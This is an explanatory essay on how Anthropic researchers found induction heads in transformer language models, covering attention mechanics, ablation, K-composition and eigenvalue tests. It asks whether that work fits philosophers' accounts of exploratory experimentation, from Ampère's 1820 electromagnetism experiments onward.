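# Induction heads as a case of exploratory experimentation

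## What do attention heads do, and what is in-context learning?

An induction head is a component of a transformer language model that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token (a word or piece of a word) and raises the probability of the token that followed it. If a text contains "The cat sat on the mat" and later "The cat", an induction head makes "sat" more likely. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), at the AI company Anthropic, named these components in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* after reverse-engineering models of at most two layers. In-context learning is the improvement in a model's predictions that comes from the text it has been given, without any change to the model. Less than three months after the first paper, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) suggested in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that induction heads might account for most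 in-context learning, in large models as well as small ones. They called their evidence for this "preliminary and indirect".

The work belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a neural network's behaviour by the computations inside it. Induction heads are still a standard example in the field. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a long survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), uses them as a case study in three chapters. The research raises three questions. Was it exploratory, meaning that it used experiments to find regularities and form concepts before there was a theory to test? How strong was the case that induction heads cause in-context learning? Has the concept lasted through four years of testing by other groups?

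### Prediction and loss

A language model takes a stretch of text and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. During training, it does this at every position in a very large body of text. After each batch, an algorithm adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) so that the tokens that came next get more probability.

The usual measure of error is the loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the right token, measured in nats. A model that is certain of the right token has a loss of 0, a probability of one half gives 0.69 nats, and a probability of 0.05 gives about 3.0. Olsson and colleagues trained models with a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens, so giving every token equal probability would have produced a loss of 11.1 nats.

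Because the scale is logarithmic, a difference in loss corresponds to a ratio of probabilities. A drop of 0.69 nats means the probability doubled, whether from 0.01 to 0.02 or from 0.4 to 0.8. For the same reason, an average loss over many tokens corresponds to the geometric mean of their probabilities, which a few very bad guesses can lower sharply. If a model gives 0.5 to one token and 0.005 to another, the ordinary average of the two probabilities is about 0.25, but the average loss is 3.0 nats, the same as if the model had given 0.05 to both.

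### Inside a transformer

A transformer first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, by looking it up in a learned table. Each position in the text then has its own running vector, which Elhage and colleagues call the residual stream. Every layer computes something from this vector and adds the result back in, so the stream is the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. After the last layer, a final step converts the vector into a score for each token in the vocabulary, and the scores into probabilities.

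Since layers only add to the stream, a late layer can use what an early one wrote, even with many layers in between. The stream can also carry several such messages at once, because it has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones, while a single attention head often works with only 64 or 128.

Elhage and colleagues begin with a transformer that has no layers. Nothing in this model moves information from one position to another, so it can only use the current token to predict the next one. The best it can do is learn how often each token follows each other token, for example that "Obama" often follows "Barack".

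Attention heads do that. A layer contains several of them, working in parallel, and each adds its own output to the stream. A head multiplies the vector at each position by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. Roughly, the query is a search request, the key is a label for the request to match, and the value is the content on offer. The head then works in four steps:

1. It compares the query at the current position with the key at that position and at every earlier one. The comparison is a dot product (multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add up), which gives each position a score.
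2. It converts the scores into weights that add up to one. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 for three positions become weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. These weights are the attention pattern, and a head "attends to" the positions where they are large.
3. It averages the values, using those weights.
4. It multiplies the average by a fourth learned matrix and adds the result to the stream at the current position.

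In symbols, if xⱼ is the vector at position j and Aᵢⱼ is the weight that position i gives to position j, then

output at i = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ · (W_O W_V xⱼ)

where W_V is the matrix that produces values and W_O is the matrix of the last step. The formula shows that a head has two separable jobs. The weights A settle where the information comes from, and they depend on queries and keys alone. The product W_O W_V settles what the head copies from there and how that affects the prediction. Elhage and colleagues call the two parts the query-key (QK) circuit and the output-value (OV) circuit. Researchers can study each on its own, for instance by running a model once to record its attention patterns and then running it again with those patterns frozen.

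The separation of the QK and OV circuits can cause errors. In a one-layer model, a single head may use an earlier "keep" to make "mind" more likely after "in", and "bay" more likely after "at". The QK circuit links "keep" with "in" and "at", and the OV circuit links "keep" with "mind" and "bay", but neither circuit involves all three words together. So the same head must also make "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely. Elhage and colleagues found many such errors by examining the weights directly.

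Most transformers alternate attention layers with MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers, which process each position separately. The MLP layers have been harder to understand. Elhage and colleagues left them out of most of their analysis, which they described as "a major weakness of our work", and studied "attention-only" models instead. This makes causal claims easier. In an attention-only model, the final scores are, up to a rescaling, a sum of one part that depends only on the current token and other parts that come from the heads, so any benefit from earlier text must come through the heads. In a model with MLP layers, those layers can combine the outputs of several heads, and the contributions no longer simply add up.

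### Snapshots and ablation

Two techniques recur in this research. The first is to save snapshots, which are copies of a model at successive points in its training. Researchers apply the same measurements to each snapshot to see which changes happen together and in what order, which they can't tell from the finished model alone. The spacing of the snapshots limits how precisely they can order the changes, because two changes that occur between one snapshot and the next look simultaneous even if they weren't.

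The second technique, ablation, removes one component's contribution while the model runs and measures what changes. The simplest way to ablate an attention head is to replace its output with zeros, so that it adds nothing to the residual stream. Olsson and colleagues compare this loosely to a gene knockout, in which biologists disable a gene and infer its function from what goes wrong. If predictions late in a text get much worse without a certain head, the model was relying on that head for them.

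The comparison with genetics also shows the limits of ablation. An animal with a conventional knockout develops without the gene from the start, whereas an ablated head was present throughout training and the rest of the model developed around it. An ablation can therefore show that a given snapshot depends on a head, but it cannot show that the ability would never have developed without it. Redundancy is a problem in both fields. If two genes or two heads do much the same thing, removing only one may have little effect, making both look unimportant.

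Choosing a replacement for the missing output is also difficult. Later layers may never have received a zero from that head during training, so some of the damage may come from the unfamiliar input rather than the lost information. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, substituted the head's average output for this reason, though they report that their findings hold under other kinds of ablation too.

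### Two meanings of in-context learning

An ablation also needs something to measure, and here the literature uses one name for two quantities.

The better-known meaning of in-context learning comes from Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3. They put worked examples of a task into the prompt, such as English sentences with their French translations, then added a new case and scored the model's answer. They typically used 10 to 100 examples, as many as the model's context could hold, and never changed its weights. GPT-3's few-shot accuracy, its score with as many examples as would fit, was 71.2% on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, compared with 68.0% with one example and 64.3% with only an instruction. Brown and colleagues deliberately left open whether a model learns a task from the examples or recognises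 one it had already learned in training.

A few months earlier, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) had reported models' loss on ordinary text, without any tasks, at each position in a context of 1,024 tokens. Later tokens were easier to predict, and the loss fell roughly as a power law, meaning that each doubling of the position cut it by about the same proportion. During training, models learned short-range patterns before longer-range ones.

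Some decline of this kind is expected. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) builds on the fact that average uncertainty about the next token cannot increase as more of the preceding text is taken into account. This is a property of language, though, and a model may use much or little of the available information. Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025), in *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning*, argue that models trained on next-token prediction will necessarily learn to use it, so in-context learning in this sense is no "exotic emergent property". *The broader spectrum of in-context learning* (2024) goes further and counts any sequence task in which context non-trivially lowers the later loss as in-context learning, with few-shot learning as a fairly narrow special case.

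Olsson and colleagues chose the falling-loss meaning because it covers everything a model gains from context and does not depend on anyone's selection of tasks. (Their co-authors included Tom Brown and Jared Kaplan, each first author of one of the two 2020 papers.) They acknowledged that this measure "fails to isolate specific behaviors of interest", but expected the general loss to track performance on specific tasks on average.

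That expectation matters a good deal, because readers who hear that induction heads explain in-context learning will mostly think of few-shot prompting. Even if few-shot learning is conceptually a special case of falling loss, it need not contribute much to the measured fall. Ordinary documents seldom consist of ten worked examples followed by a question, while names, phrases and topics recur in nearly all of them. Yin and Steinhardt compared few-shot learning with the fall in loss in 12 models. They found that the heads that mattered most for one were not those that mattered most for the other, and concluded that the two "measure two very different things". Some researchers now routinely report both. Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) do so in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* and describe them as "related but distinct measurements".

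### The token-loss difference

To turn falling loss into a single number, Olsson and colleagues compared two positions, the 50th token and the 500th, averaging over 10,000 stretches of text, each 512 tokens long. By the 50th token the language and the type of document are usually clear, and the 500th is close to the end. They admit that the choice was somewhat arbitrary, but found that other positions led to the same conclusions. Yin and Steinhardt gave the quantity the more neutral name of token-loss difference:

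token-loss difference = loss at token 50 − loss at token 500

A larger token-loss difference means more in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues' "in-context learning score" reverses the subtraction, so a score of −0.4 is a token-loss difference of 0.4.

Suppose a model's average loss is 3.0 nats at the 50th token and 2.6 nats at the 500th, a token-loss difference of 0.4 nats. The geometric mean of the probability it gives the right token is then about 0.050 at the 50th token and 0.074 at the 500th, which is about 1.5 times as high (e^0.4 ≈ 1.49). Olsson and colleagues found differences of roughly 0.4 nats in trained models of very different sizes, provided the models had more than one layer.

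The same 0.4 nats can arise in different ways. Every token might become 1.5 times as likely, or nine tokens in ten might not change while the tenth, perhaps a name that has already appeared, becomes 55 times as likely. Distinguishing these cases requires the losses on individual tokens.

A high value also doesn't show that a model is good, because the measure records improvement from a starting point that differs between models. Kapl and colleagues compared a standard model of 3 billion parameters with a "looped" one, which runs the same block of layers twice and so has fewer distinct layers. They smoothed the measure by averaging over positions 40 to 60 and 490 to 510. The looped model's loss fell more between the early and late tokens, but it was still higher than the standard model's at the end of the text.

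## What makes an experiment exploratory?

Whether the research on induction heads was exploratory depends on what "exploratory" means. Philosophers of science long thought of experiments mainly as tests. On this "standard view", a scientist derives a prediction from a theory and runs an experiment to check it. Many famous experiments fit this description. *Varieties of Exploratory Experimentation in Nanotoxicology* (Elliott, 2007) gives the example of Arthur Eddington's eclipse observations, which tested whether stars near the Sun would appear shifted as general relativity predicts or as Newtonian theory does. Eddington knew before he began which outcomes mattered and what each would mean.

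The historian of science Friedrich Steinle described a practice he called exploratory experimentation in *Entering New Fields* (1997). He found it mostly in periods when scientists had no theory of a phenomenon and sometimes no suitable concepts for it. Richard Burian, a philosopher of biology, independently used the same term that year.

### Steinle's account

Steinle (2016), in *Research Practice, Experiment, and Concept Formation*, argues that scientists need concepts that fit a phenomenon before they can state a hypothesis about it and test it. An unexpected discovery can leave them with an effect that anyone can reproduce but nobody can describe properly. Experiments can't yet test hypotheses about such an effect, so they help create the terms needed to state them. *Challenging Established Concepts* (Steinle 2002) opens with a similar thought from the physician Ludwik Fleck, who wrote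 in 1935 that the newer a field is, the less well defined its experiments are.

The argument relies on Steinle's distinction between concepts, empirical laws and theories, which philosophers have often blurred by calling all three "theory". Scientists use a concept when they class an effect as electrical rather than magnetic. They state an empirical law when they describe the regular pattern of lines in a spectrum, and they need a theory, quantum mechanics, to explain that pattern by what happens inside atoms. If all of this counted as theory, no experiment could be free of theory. The distinction lets Steinle say that an experimenter who has no theory may still be working methodically on concepts and laws.

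Elliott finds four features in Steinle's case studies. Most prominently, the experimenter varies the conditions systematically. The purpose is to find regularities, often of the form "if this, then that", and stating them often requires new or revised concepts. The experimenter also tries to reduce the experiment to the conditions the effect needs, so that the regularity is easy to see. Steinle himself had written in 1997 of "typical guidelines", which are looser than a definition.

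Burian's case was Jean Brachet's study of nucleic acids in cells between 1938 and 1952. Brachet and his colleagues tried to find out where and when nucleic acids appear, and which changes in the cell accompany them. Some of their techniques were new and could easily mislead, so they checked each one against several others. The philosopher Jutta Schickore concluded that Burian and Steinle were describing quite different things, since Burian stresses confirmation by independent methods and Steinle stresses variation and new concepts. Beauchemin and Staley disagree in *The epistemological significance of exploratory experimentation*, arguing that any inquiry involves both using resources and criticising them, and that Steinle and Burian each concentrated on one of these activities.

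### Ampère in September 1820

Steinle's best-known case begins in July 1820, when Hans Christian Ørsted announced that a compass needle turns when it is near a wire joining the two ends of a battery. Other researchers repeated the experiment easily but struggled to describe what they saw. Physicists were used to describing forces as attractions and repulsions, but this effect seemed to be neither. The needle turned sideways, in a direction that depended on the arrangement. Assis explains that when a current runs from south to north, the needle's north end swings east if the wire is below it and west if the wire is above. Steinle notes that early reports often took half a page to describe a set-up of one battery, one wire and one needle, and the description still applied only to that experiment.

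André-Marie Ampère, a mathematics professor who was new to electricity and magnetism, attended the session of the Paris Academy of Sciences on 4 September 1820, according to the engineering association IEEE. Four weeks later he had written up his own results in his *Memoir Presented to the Royal Academy of Sciences, October 2, 1820*, which appeared in English translation in 2025 and shows how many things he varied. He opened and closed the circuit, and a magnetic needle moved only while it was closed. He put needles above the wire, below it and on the battery itself. At Laplace's suggestion he used a very long wire, and the needle still moved at a great distance from the battery. When he made pure water, a poor conductor, part of the circuit, the needle turned only slightly, but it turned further when he added nitric acid.

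One rule, which didn't depend on compass points, covered all the positions of the needle. For a person lying along the wire and looking towards the needle, with the current running from feet to head, the needle's north end always turns to the left. If the current runs north and the needle is below the wire, the person is face down with west on the left, and the north end does turn west. If the needle is above the wire, the person is face up with east on the left, and the north end turns east.

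The rule does need the concept of a current with a direction, which Ampère had to work out. Blondel and Benseghir (2017) argue that Ørsted's contemporaries did not at first understand his experiment as a current deflecting a needle. The familiar electrical quantity was tension, which an electrometer detects at the ends of an unconnected battery. Ampère pointed out that closing the circuit makes the tension vanish, or almost vanish, just as the needle starts to move, so tension could not be what moved it. He called what happens in a closed circuit an "electric current" and took its direction to be that of positive electricity.

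Ampère now used the needle to detect currents and called the instrument a galvanometer. He first used it to find out whether the current also runs through the battery. A needle on the battery and a needle above the wire turned opposite ways, as the rule implies if the current flows round a closed loop, out through the wire and back through the battery. To rule out the objection that the needle was responding to a connecting strip of metal, he used a battery with its zinc and copper plates joined across their whole faces. This was a test of sorts, of how far his own new rule applied.

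He also simplified the effect. The angle of an ordinary compass needle near a wire depends on both the Earth's magnetism and the current. Lecture slides from NYU describe Ampère's "astatic" needle, which he mounted to turn in a plane perpendicular to the Earth's action. Without that interference, the needle sets itself at a right angle to the wire.

The memoir then describes two parallel wires without a magnet, which attracted each other when their currents ran in the same direction and repelled each other when the currents ran in opposite directions. Ampère went on to propose a full theory, that magnets owe their properties to currents inside them. In later years he also ran experiments of the standard kind, which test a theory's predictions. Hofmann (2026), in *The providential timing of scientific discovery*, recounts how Ampère burst into tears in 1826 when an experiment failed to give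 the result that his theory of magnetism predicted. A revised version succeeded soon afterwards. In his first weeks of experiments, Ampère could not have been disappointed in this way because he had no theory from which to predict a result.

Steinle bases his reconstruction of those weeks on manuscripts that Ampère wrote at the time and that earlier historians did not know. He argues from them that Ampère had no clear research programme for about the first three weeks. Steinle relies on the manuscripts because he thinks scientists usually present their work in terms that only became available because of it. Ampère's printed memoir, for example, opens with definitions of tension and current, as if he had them from the start. Hofmann accepts exploratory experiments as one reason for Ampère's rapid success, but he also lists Ampère's metaphysical beliefs and his distance from the dominant school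 of French physics.

The experiments also did not determine the concepts. A year later, in London, Michael Faraday studied the same effects in much the same exploratory way. His work laid the foundations for a physics of lines of force, while Ampère's led to forces acting at a distance between small elements of current. The two schemes were incompatible, and physicists were still arguing about them decades later.

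### How much theory is too much?

Ampère started with almost no theory of what he was studying, but few scientists today do. Elliott's own example comes from nanotoxicology, the study of harm from particles smaller than about 100 nanometres. Toxicologists traditionally expect harm to grow with the mass of the dose. With nanoparticles, a smaller mass can do as much harm or more if its total surface area is larger. Since nobody knew which properties mattered most, an expert group in 2005 recommended measuring fifteen of them, including size, shape, surface charge and storage history, and looking for effects in many kinds of tissue. Researchers still used the old theory, but mainly as a starting point that they expected to correct.

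According to Elliott, exploratory experiments all involve extensive variation and don't aim to test a theory. They differ in aim, in the role of theory and in method, and Steinle's cases take up just one position in Elliott's scheme.

| Dimension | Steinle's cases | Other possibilities |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Find regularities and develop concepts | Isolate or manipulate an entity; develop techniques, instruments or simulations; resolve an anomaly |
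| Role of theory | Minimal | Background information; starting point or foil; exploratory strategies that organise a whole field |
| Way of varying conditions | One investigator changes parts of a set-up | Several techniques for one phenomenon; instruments that collect masses of data; a community sharing out the work; models and simulations |

One objection is that toxicologists know they are looking for toxic effects. Elliott replies that some of the scientists in Steinle's cases also knew what effect they were looking for, such as a current produced by moving a magnet, but not which conditions governed it. A more general worry is that so broad a scheme will count nearly every experiment as exploratory. Eddington's observations show that it doesn't, although Elliott concedes that even a strict test may depend on much exploratory work to get the instruments right.

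Kenneth Waters in 2004 and Laura Franklin in 2005 had already argued that theory can inform an experiment without directing it. Franklin distinguishes background theory from the local theory that an experiment might test. Her examples include experiments in which biologists measured the activity of vast numbers of yeast genes at once, hoping to find some that regulate the cell cycle. They needed to know a lot about genes and cell division, but their instruments let them look at so many genes together that they didn't need a hypothesis about any particular one.

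Waters bases his case on classical genetics between the 1920s and the 1940s. Geneticists then had a successful theory of how organisms inherit traits, and they used it as a tool rather than organising their research around testing it. Given a mutant organism, they worked out which form of a gene was responsible and which chromosome it was on, and so learned about the process that the mutation had disrupted, which often had nothing to do with inheritance. If Waters is right, a well-confirmed theory can make exploration easier, and whether an experiment is exploratory depends on whether researchers are trying to test the theory or using it to find out about something else.

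### Same procedures, different aims

Beauchemin and Staley doubt that anyone can tell whether an experiment is exploratory from its procedures alone. Their evidence comes from the Large Hadron Collider, where physicists look for phenomena that the Standard Model of particle physics can't explain. In a targeted search, they simulate what a specific theory beyond the Standard Model predicts, then select the collisions that give them the best chance of detecting it. In a signature-based search, they choose a type of collision outcome, such as two jets of particles, without tuning the selection to any one theory. They base the selection largely on what their detector measures well, and look for any excess over what the Standard Model predicts.

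The signature-based search seems clearly exploratory, but Beauchemin and Staley found that four criteria drawn from the earlier literature could not pick it out. The criteria were that the experiment tests no prediction of a prior theory, varies conditions, helps to generate new concepts or other representations, and uses theory only in ways that earlier authors had recognised. Physicists use speculative theories to decide which signatures to examine, and when they find nothing new they use the data to set limits on those theories. Varying conditions doesn't distinguish exploratory searches from searches that test a theory, because physicists have to vary conditions in every experiment to estimate their uncertainties. The search for unexpected peaks in two-jet data works very much like the search for the Higgs boson, which the Standard Model had predicted.

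Targeted and signature-based searches differ in their aim, and so in the mistake that physicists most want to avoid. In a targeted search, physicists have to guard against a false claim of discovery, whereas in a signature-based search they are more concerned about missing something. This affects which collisions they select and what they can conclude if they find nothing. After a targeted search, they can usually set strong limits on the theory in question. After a signature-based search, they can argue that any new signal in that type of collision would have shown up, though their limits on a particular theory will typically be weaker.

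Beauchemin and Staley use this contrast to answer a challenge from Schickore. She had pointed out that a follower of Karl Popper could accept everything in Steinle's histories and still say that exploration only helps scientists think of ideas, and that only testing bears on whether the ideas are justified. They reply that exploration at the collider changes the justification itself, because the two kinds of search need different arguments to support their results.

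The checklist's failure shows only that a procedure isn't exploratory in itself. Beauchemin and Staley wrote the criteria themselves, deliberately left out aims and context, and do not attribute the list to any earlier author. Criteria that take into account what the researchers were trying to do might work better, though Beauchemin and Staley have doubts about that too.

### Open concepts

Psychologists often use "exploratory" for any analysis they didn't plan before seeing the data. Feest and Devezer, in *Toward a More Accurate Notion of Exploratory Research (And Why it Matters)*, object that this ignores how researchers produced the data and excuses careless or selective analysis as long as it is honestly labelled exploratory. They point out that nobody would send explorers to the Arctic without a plan and reliable equipment. On their account, exploratory research has two crucial features.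 Researchers systematically vary the conditions of an experiment or a model, and they do so in a state of conceptual openness, meaning it isn't yet clear how far the existing concepts apply.

Exploration can be open in this sense even if researchers start with concepts and expectations. Someone looking for food in unfamiliar country already has a concept of food and some idea of how it looks and smells, but may come back with a wider concept of what is edible. Feest and Devezer therefore allow theory to guide exploration. They also think exploration takes place over many projects, so a single paper may not contain all of it.

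By this standard, the signature-based searches look less exploratory than Ampère's work. Ampère had to settle what a current was before he could state his rule. The physicists can search very broadly and are open to surprises, but they describe what they find in terms such as "electron", "jet" and "energy", which they have little reason to revise.

### Five tests

Steinle's guidelines, with these later corrections, give five tests for a piece of research:

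1. No theory of the phenomenon directs the work. Researchers may rely on background theory, but they do not choose their experiments mainly to check what a theory of this phenomenon predicts.
2. The researchers vary many conditions systematically, in order to learn what the effect depends on. Variation that only serves to estimate the uncertainty of a result is not enough.
3. The results are if-then regularities, which say what happens under which conditions. They need not explain why.
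4. The researchers form or revise concepts. By the end, they describe the phenomenon in terms that they did not have at the start, or that have changed their meaning.
5. The researchers reduce the effect to its necessary conditions, by finding an arrangement that leaves out whatever the effect can do without.

The first test is the hardest to apply, because it concerns the researchers' aims, and a published paper may make those aims look tidier than they were at the time. The answers can also change as a project goes on, as they did for Ampère once he had a theory of magnetism to defend.

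## How were induction heads found, and how do they work?

Steinle could follow Ampère's first weeks through his manuscripts, but there is less evidence of how researchers found induction heads. It consists mainly of two papers, their author contribution statements, and a later interview with one of the researchers.

Both statements give a leading role to Chris Olah, a researcher at Anthropic. Elhage and colleagues write that he discovered induction heads, and that he and Neel Nanda analysed the small models, building on earlier experiments by Nelson Elhage and Catherine Olsson. Olsson and colleagues write that he was also the first to see the "induction bump", a brief bump in a two-layer model's loss curve during training, which marks the phase change. He then thought to check what had changed most in the losses on individual tokens, and made the connection to in-context learning.

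Neither statement includes dates, so it is unclear whether Olah saw the bump or the heads first. The name "induction bump" doesn't show which came first, because he or his colleagues could have chosen it long afterwards. In 2023 an interviewer on the podcast AXRP asked Nanda why induction heads were the first thing the group found. He replied that he had joined Anthropic after the discovery and couldn't speak to the history.

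The first paper, dated 22 December 2021, is about small models, but it already reports that large models form many induction heads and that these seem to drive in-context learning in models of all sizes. The group must have had some of its results on large models before it published its account of the small ones, so the order of publication is not a reliable guide to the order in which the work was done either.

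There are also two explanations of how researchers first noticed the heads. Nanda guesses that they were easy to see. If a passage recurs 100 tokens later, an induction head attends 99 positions back from each token of the repeat, which produces a diagonal stripe in a picture of the attention pattern. Elhage and colleagues write that they first looked at the heads in their two-layer model because the weights suggested an unusually strong connection to an earlier head. Both could be true, since Olah may have come across such heads in other models before this one.

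### From no layers to two

In their 2021 paper, Elhage and colleagues start with a model with no layers, which can use only the current token, and add one layer at a time. With one attention layer, each head can also use an earlier token, and the model learns patterns they call skip-trigrams, in which a token A somewhere earlier in the text and the current token B make C more likely to come next.

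Most heads in their one-layer models used much of their capacity for copying, which means predicting a token that appeared earlier in the text, or a similar one. In one model, 10 of the 12 heads were clearly copying. Such a head attends to earlier tokens that could plausibly come next and makes them more likely. Plausibility depends on what the model learned in training about which tokens follow which. The head can't use information about which tokens have followed which in the current text.

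Some one-layer heads behave like induction heads in one special case. Many tokenizers have a single token for " Ralph" with a space in front, but split the name into "R" and "alph" when there is no space, for instance after an opening quotation mark. These heads attend from "R" back to " Ralph" and predict "alph". This works only because the model has learned this particular link between whole names and their fragments.

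In the two-layer model, some second-layer heads did something more general. When the researchers ran the model on the first paragraph of a Harry Potter novel, these heads often attended to earlier copies of the token that was about to come next, for example in the names "Dursley" and "Potters". The researchers gave this little weight because it was a single, well-known paragraph, but they suspected that the heads found the current token earlier in the text and copied whatever came after it.

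| Layers | What the model can use | Effect after a second "D", in a text that contains "Dursley" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The current token | Favours the usual continuations of "D" |
| 1 | The current token and single earlier tokens | Favours earlier tokens that usually follow "D" |
| 2 | Earlier tokens, and what came before each of them | Favours "urs", because it followed "D" in this text |

To test the rule, they drew tokens at random from the whole vocabulary and repeated the sequence three times. What the model has learned about language doesn't help predict the next token in such a text, so a head that looked for plausible continuations would fail, while one that followed the suspected rule would work as soon as the sequence began to repeat. The second-layer heads did attend to the right positions. This is good evidence about what the heads do, but the researchers still had to explain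 how they do it.

### The mechanism in one sentence of text

The difficulty is that the induction head has to attend to a token because of the token before it. Suppose a model splits "Dursley" into "D", "urs" and "ley", and has read "Mr Dursley and Mrs D". To predict "urs", the head must find the earlier "urs", and only the "D" before it shows that this is the right place to look.

Two heads in different layers solve this together. The table shows how they do this in the example, with attention scores and weights invented for illustration. Position 0 holds a special token that marks the start of the text.

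| Position | Token | What the previous-token head adds | Induction head's score from the last "D" | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | start | nothing useful | 4 | 0.02 |
| 1 | Mr | "preceded by start" | 0 | 0.0003 |
| 2 | D | "preceded by Mr" | 0 | 0.0003 |
| 3 | urs | "preceded by D" | 8 | 0.98 |
| 4 | ley | "preceded by urs" | 0 | 0.0003 |
| 5 | and | "preceded by ley" | 0 | 0.0003 |
| 6 | Mrs | "preceded by and" | 0 | 0.0003 |
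| 7 | D | "preceded by Mrs" | 0 | 0.0003 |

1. In the first layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it. It copies the identity of that token into the residual stream, in dimensions that the token's own vector hardly uses. Position 3 now holds both "urs" and "preceded by D".
2. In the second layer, the induction head forms a query at position 7 that amounts to "preceded by D". It gets this from the current token alone.
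3. The induction head's keys come from what the previous-token head wrote. The key at position 3 matches the query, so this position gets nearly all the attention. The earlier "D" at position 2 gets almost none, because its key records "Mr".
4. The head copies the token it attends to. The value at position 3 carries "urs", and the head's output raises the score of "urs" as the next token.

A model gives each possible next token a score called a logit. Suppose there are only three possible next tokens, and that without the induction head their logits are 2 for "avis", 1 for "ixon" and 0 for "urs". Their probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the head adds 3.9 to the logit of "urs", the probability of "urs" rises to 0.83, and the loss on this token falls from 2.4 nats to 0.2.

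If the text does continue with "urs", the same two heads repeat the process. The query now matches "preceded by urs" at position 4, and the induction head promotes "ley". In this way, an induction head can help a model reproduce a whole passage token by token.

When the current token has not appeared before, no key matches. In the example, the start token would then get an attention weight of 0.89. Elhage and colleagues found that induction heads attend to the first token by default in such cases. The value vectors at such default positions are small, so the head adds very little to the prediction.

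The previous-token head needs only the positions of tokens, not their identities. The models in the 2021 paper add a code for each position, made of sine and cosine waves, just before computing queries and keys. Moving one position back corresponds to rotating this code, and a head can learn the rotation. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025), a collection of hand-built transformer components, gives another method, in which the attention score from position i to position j is 2(i − 1)j − j². This score is highest at the previous position. For position 7, the scores of positions 5, 6 and 7 are 35, 36 and 35. Multiplying all the scores by five would give position 6 about 99% of the attention.

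### K-composition

The mechanism can also be written as a formula, which shows exactly where the second layer matters. A head's attention score depends on the vectors at two positions and on a single matrix, W_QK, which combines the head's query and key matrices (W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K):

score from i to j = xᵢᵀ W_QK xⱼ

If we ignore position, xᵢ and xⱼ in the first layer are just the vectors of the tokens at i and j. If e(t) is the vector of token t, the score is e(tᵢ)ᵀ W_QK e(tⱼ), which depends only on the two tokens.

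By the second layer, the previous-token head has added its output. If P is the product W_O W_V for that head, the vector at position j is roughly

xⱼ = e(tⱼ) + P e(tⱼ₋₁) + the outputs of other heads

Putting this into the score gives several terms, including

e(tᵢ)ᵀ W_QK P e(tⱼ₋₁)

This term compares the current token with the token before position j. If the matrix W_QK P gives high values to matching tokens, the head will attend to any position where the preceding token matches the current one. This is the QK circuit of an induction head. The OV circuit is simpler, because it only has to raise the logit of the token the head attends to.

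Elhage and colleagues call this arrangement K-composition because the later head computes its keys from an earlier head's output. A later head can also compute its queries (Q-composition) or its values (V-composition) from an earlier head's output. Q- and K-composition change which positions the later head attends to, while V-composition changes what information it moves, so that two heads in a row act like one longer-range head. To test how much V-composition mattered, the researchers froze all the attention patterns and removed only the paths that run through the values of two heads in succession. This had little effect on the model's loss.

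To measure K-composition between two heads, they compared the size of the product W_QK P with the sizes of its factors:

strength = ‖W_QK P‖ / (‖W_QK‖ ‖P‖)

Here ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. They then subtracted the value expected for random matrices of the same shape. A high result means the second head reads from the dimensions the first one writes to. In the published diagram, the only substantial composition was K-composition between one first-layer head and a few second-layer heads, which were the induction heads.

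But the diagram was wrong. Olah explained in a later correction that the team's software had rearranged the matrices to save time, which is valid for eigenvalues but not for norms. The program therefore measured how much the dimensions of the later head's query overlapped with those of the information moved by the earlier head. An induction head needs this overlap, so the faulty measure picked out induction heads and hid most other composition. If the measure did first draw the researchers to these heads, the bug probably made them easier to find.

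The corrected diagram still shows strong K-composition with the previous-token head. It also shows that two of the induction heads rely on another first-layer head, which attends to the last several tokens. The two-head circuit is therefore the simplest version of the mechanism, and even this small model used a more complicated version as well.

### Reading the mechanism from the weights

The random-token experiment tested the heads' behaviour. Elhage and colleagues also wanted to check the mechanism in the weights, without running the model. If W_E is the table of token vectors, W_U the final step that turns vectors into logits, and C the product W_O W_V for the induction head, two matrices describe the whole circuit:

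matching = W_Eᵀ W_QK P W_E

copying = W_U C W_E

Each matrix has one row and one column for every token in the vocabulary. The first contains each current token's attention score for each possible preceding token. The second contains the effect of attending to each token on the logit of every possible next token. In an induction head, both matrices should link each token mainly with itself. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each matrix has about 2.5 billion entries, which is too many to check by reading.

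The researchers summarised the matrices by their eigenvalues. An eigenvector of a matrix is a vector that the matrix only multiplies by a number, and that number is the eigenvalue. A positive eigenvalue in the copying matrix means that some combination of tokens raises its own logits. In a random matrix, positive and negative eigenvalues should be about equally common. Olsson and colleagues measured the balance by dividing the sum of the eigenvalues by the sum of their absolute values. The result is 1 if all are positive and −1 if all are negative.

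For example, with a vocabulary of two tokens, a copying matrix could have rows (3, 1) and (1, 3). Each token then raises its own logit by 3 and the other's by 1. The eigenvalues are 4 and 2, so the balance is 1. If the rows are instead (1, 3) and (3, 1), each token mostly promotes the other one. The eigenvalues become 4 and −2, and the balance drops to 0.33.

All the induction heads in the two-layer model had strongly positive eigenvalues in both matrices, as the proposed mechanism requires. The researchers had selected these heads for their K-composition, which is also part of one of the matrices, but they argue that this does not make the test circular. They selected only for the strength of the connection, and a strong connection could just as well have had mostly negative eigenvalues. The selection did not involve the copying matrix at all.

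The eigenvalue test for copying can fail in unusual cases. A matrix with rows (5, −4) and (2, −1) has positive eigenvalues, 3 and 1, yet the second token lowers its own logit by 1. The researchers accepted that positive eigenvalues show copying only "on average", but they used the test because it agreed with other measures and with their inspection of the weights.

### Why one layer is not enough

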